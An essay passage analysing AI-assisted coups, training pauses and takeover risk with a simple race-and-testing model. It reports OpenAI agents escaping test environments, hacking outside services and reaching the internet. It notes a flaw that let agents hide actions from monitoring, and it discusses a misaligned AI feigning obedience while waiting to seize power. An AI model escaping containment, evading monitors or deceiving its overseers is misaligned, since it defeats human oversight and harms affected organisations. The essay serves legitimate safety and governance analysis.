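Open developers sometimes pause training because of risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, though Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training continued. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

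In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI used, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By then it had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

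So a company in a fierce race can stop briefly when something goes wrong. OpenAI used the September pause to strengthen the barriers around its models, but 11 days would tell it little about whether those models had hidden goals. Stopping for months would be a much harder test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in September that pacing AI development did not mean stopping, but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

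In the model, an 11-day pause is no riskier for a plotter than for a developer. At r = 0.05, the chance that a rival finishes first because of the pause is slightly under 2%, and at h = 0.05, the chance that investigators discover the plot is the same. At r = 0.2 or h = 0.2, the chance is 7%.

Conspirators and open developers differ more in how an accident would affect them. After the July incident, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A plotter whose AI broke into a stranger's computers could hardly notify the victim. The victim would investigate anyway, and each day the plotter spent repairing the AI would give the investigators more time.

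Suppose the break-in leads both a developer and a plotter to put the risk of misalignment back at 50%. The developer's r stays at 0.05, so it tests for another 4.4 months and acts at a 5% risk. The plotter's discovery rate jumps from 0.05 to 0.2, which cuts testing from 3.4 months to 1.1 and raises the accepted risk from 9% to 29%. An accident therefore shortens the plotter's testing even though it is evidence that the AI needs more.

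OpenAI also had outside help finding weaknesses in its internal systems, while a plotter would have to find them alone. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

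A plotter inside a company might still benefit from a public pause. Rivals may slow down at the same time, and nobody would think it odd to run extra safety tests. But a company that has just had an accident watches its systems more closely, so the discovery rate would probably rise.

Amodei has proposed two measures that would affect developers and plotters differently. He wants companies to agree on limits to the pace of development, and to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their systems. If the agreement lowered r from 0.2 to 0.05, the open developer's accepted risk would fall from 17% to 5% and the plotter's from 23% to 13%. The evaluators would help an open developer find faults. They would also raise the discovery rate, so there would probably be fewer but hastier plots.

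### Training advanced AI in secret

Some lawful companies might work almost as secretly as plotters do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2025 that training highly advanced AI in secret would be unsafe and unethical. Only a few people inside the company could look for signs of misalignment, and outside scientists could not correct their mistakes. Secrecy would also give great power to whoever ran the project.

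Kokotajlo's safety argument concerns k, the rate at which testing reduces the risk. Suppose secrecy halves k from 0.5 to 0.25 a month. A plotter with a discovery rate of 0.05 a month then tests for 4.4 months instead of 3.4, but acts at a 17% risk instead of 9%. Secrecy would add to the risk even if the plotter did not fear arrest, and it would also do so for a lawful company that worked in secret.

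Kokotajlo's argument and the race model, in which teams are safest when they know least, seem to conflict, but they are about different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about one another's capability, from which they can judge how close the race is. Kokotajlo wants outsiders to see whether a system is safe. A company could publish its safety tests and say little about its next model, though the tests would reveal something about its progress.

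Companies already use new systems before the public sees them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to work first inside the companies that build them, for example on AI research, and think competition may lead companies to release less to the public. They found no public evidence on whether companies scrutinize such systems less, but consider it plausible. They also worry that a company might unknowingly entrust its research to a system covertly pursuing its own goals. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would itself encourage secrecy.

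If these forecasts are right, open developers and conspirators could each become more like the other. Lawful companies would lose outside testers, and a plotter in such a company would have fewer people to hide from. Because discovery would be less likely, the plotter would test for longer, but less effectively without outside testers.

### Whether a successful coup would lower the risk afterwards

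A coup might also change the danger that remains afterward. In the 2025 online discussion of the work by Davidson and colleagues, one commenter argued that a human takeover might be good news. Suppose a coup would destroy a tenth of the future's value but end the race that creates most of the danger from AI, while an AI takeover would destroy nearly all of the future's value. Then making a coup more likely would be worthwhile for anyone who thought the chance of an AI takeover was above 10%.

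The commenter's reasoning is correct if coups replace the other possible outcomes in proportion to their probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover without a coup and a 70% chance that nobody takes over. On average, the outcomes a coup replaces would have lost 30% of the future's value, while the coup loses only 10%.

Finnveden agreed that the remaining risk would be much lower after a successful coup. The race inside the country would be over, and people would have learned something about the AI from seeing it seize a country and hand back the power. But he thought coups would mostly replace outcomes in which nobody takes over. Plotters can hardly use humans to check the AI, so a misaligned system could easily keep the power. If the AI returned it, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup.

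His point can reverse the commenter's conclusion. If only 5% of the futures that coups replace would have ended in an AI takeover, a coup prevents an average loss of 5% but causes a loss of 10%. The two losses are equal when the share is 10%, and nobody knows the actual share.

Davidson doubted that the remaining risk would be much lower. The international race would probably continue, he wrote, and an AI that gave power back to its user might only be waiting, because it still found humans useful. He also thought that a world that had failed to prevent a coup had probably neglected alignment too. Almost nobody wants a coup, and some of the precautions against one, such as checking AI systems for hidden goals, would also reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

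Finnveden replied that an AI able to carry out a coup would already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably also end the international race. He conceded that this would not work if the race were close. He also said the disagreement depends partly on definitions. If the AI was certain to end up in control and was only using the human ruler for a time, the event could count as either a human or an AI takeover.

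How much a plotter learns from the handover depends on how patient a misaligned AI would be. If a plotter launches a coup at a 9% risk of misalignment and the AI obeys after the victory, the risk is now zero if every misaligned AI would have seized power at once, about 5% if half would have waited, and still 9% if all would have waited. Davidson's position is well supported here, because a deceptive AI that behaved well through months of testing would have little reason to reveal itself on the first day of the new government.

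Davidson also raised an objection about the time before any coup. If people believe AI could give them personal control of a country, they value winning the race more and fear losing it more, which raises L in the formula for everyone who is racing. A misaligned AI could also offer ambitious people power in exchange for more influence of its own. Davidson compared this to how the Spanish conquerors of the Americas turned local rivals against each other.

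The commenter's figure of one-tenth is questionable too, since Davidson has argued that one person taking over the world might be worse than an AI doing so. The discussion also compares only the outcomes of successful coups, but someone deciding whether coups are good news would have to count the plots that end in launching a misaligned AI.

### Whether the builder would rule at all

Some people who fear superintelligence think whoever builds it is more likely to die along with everyone else than to rule, so they think the discussion starts from a mistaken assumption.

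The argument begins with an AI that does exactly what its owner says. A new ruler orders it to rebuild the capital as fast as possible, and it strips the surrounding farmland for materials. The ruler can add conditions, but no list covers everything the ruler would mind losing. An AI that instead tries to do what the ruler means has to predict the ruler's opinions on questions the ruler has never considered. Some of those opinions will contradict one another, and others will depend on the ruler's mood or how the AI words the question.

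A superintelligent AI could also easily influence what the ruler wants. If it obeyed every order, including drunken ones, it would have a reason to steer the ruler towards wishes that were easy to satisfy. To serve the ruler well, it would have to care about what the ruler would want after careful reflection. People who hold this view consider this an extremely narrow target, and think an AI that narrowly missed it would at best keep the ruler as a puppet.

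If they are right, the risk has a very high floor, and who builds the system matters much less. With a floor of 40%, the open developer at r = 0.05 acts at a 42% risk and the plotter at h = 0.05 acts at 45%. Both should refuse to launch if they understand the danger and fear an AI takeover enough. The developer could then explain the decision publicly and try to persuade rivals to stop, while the plotter couldn't warn anyone without confessing.

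Others reply that a small group could stay in power without superintelligence, using mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and software that replaces officials. All of these need much weaker AI than killing everyone would. The plotters could then win and rule for years with AI that was only roughly loyal. The question of whether anyone can control a superintelligence would return when the new government decided to build one.
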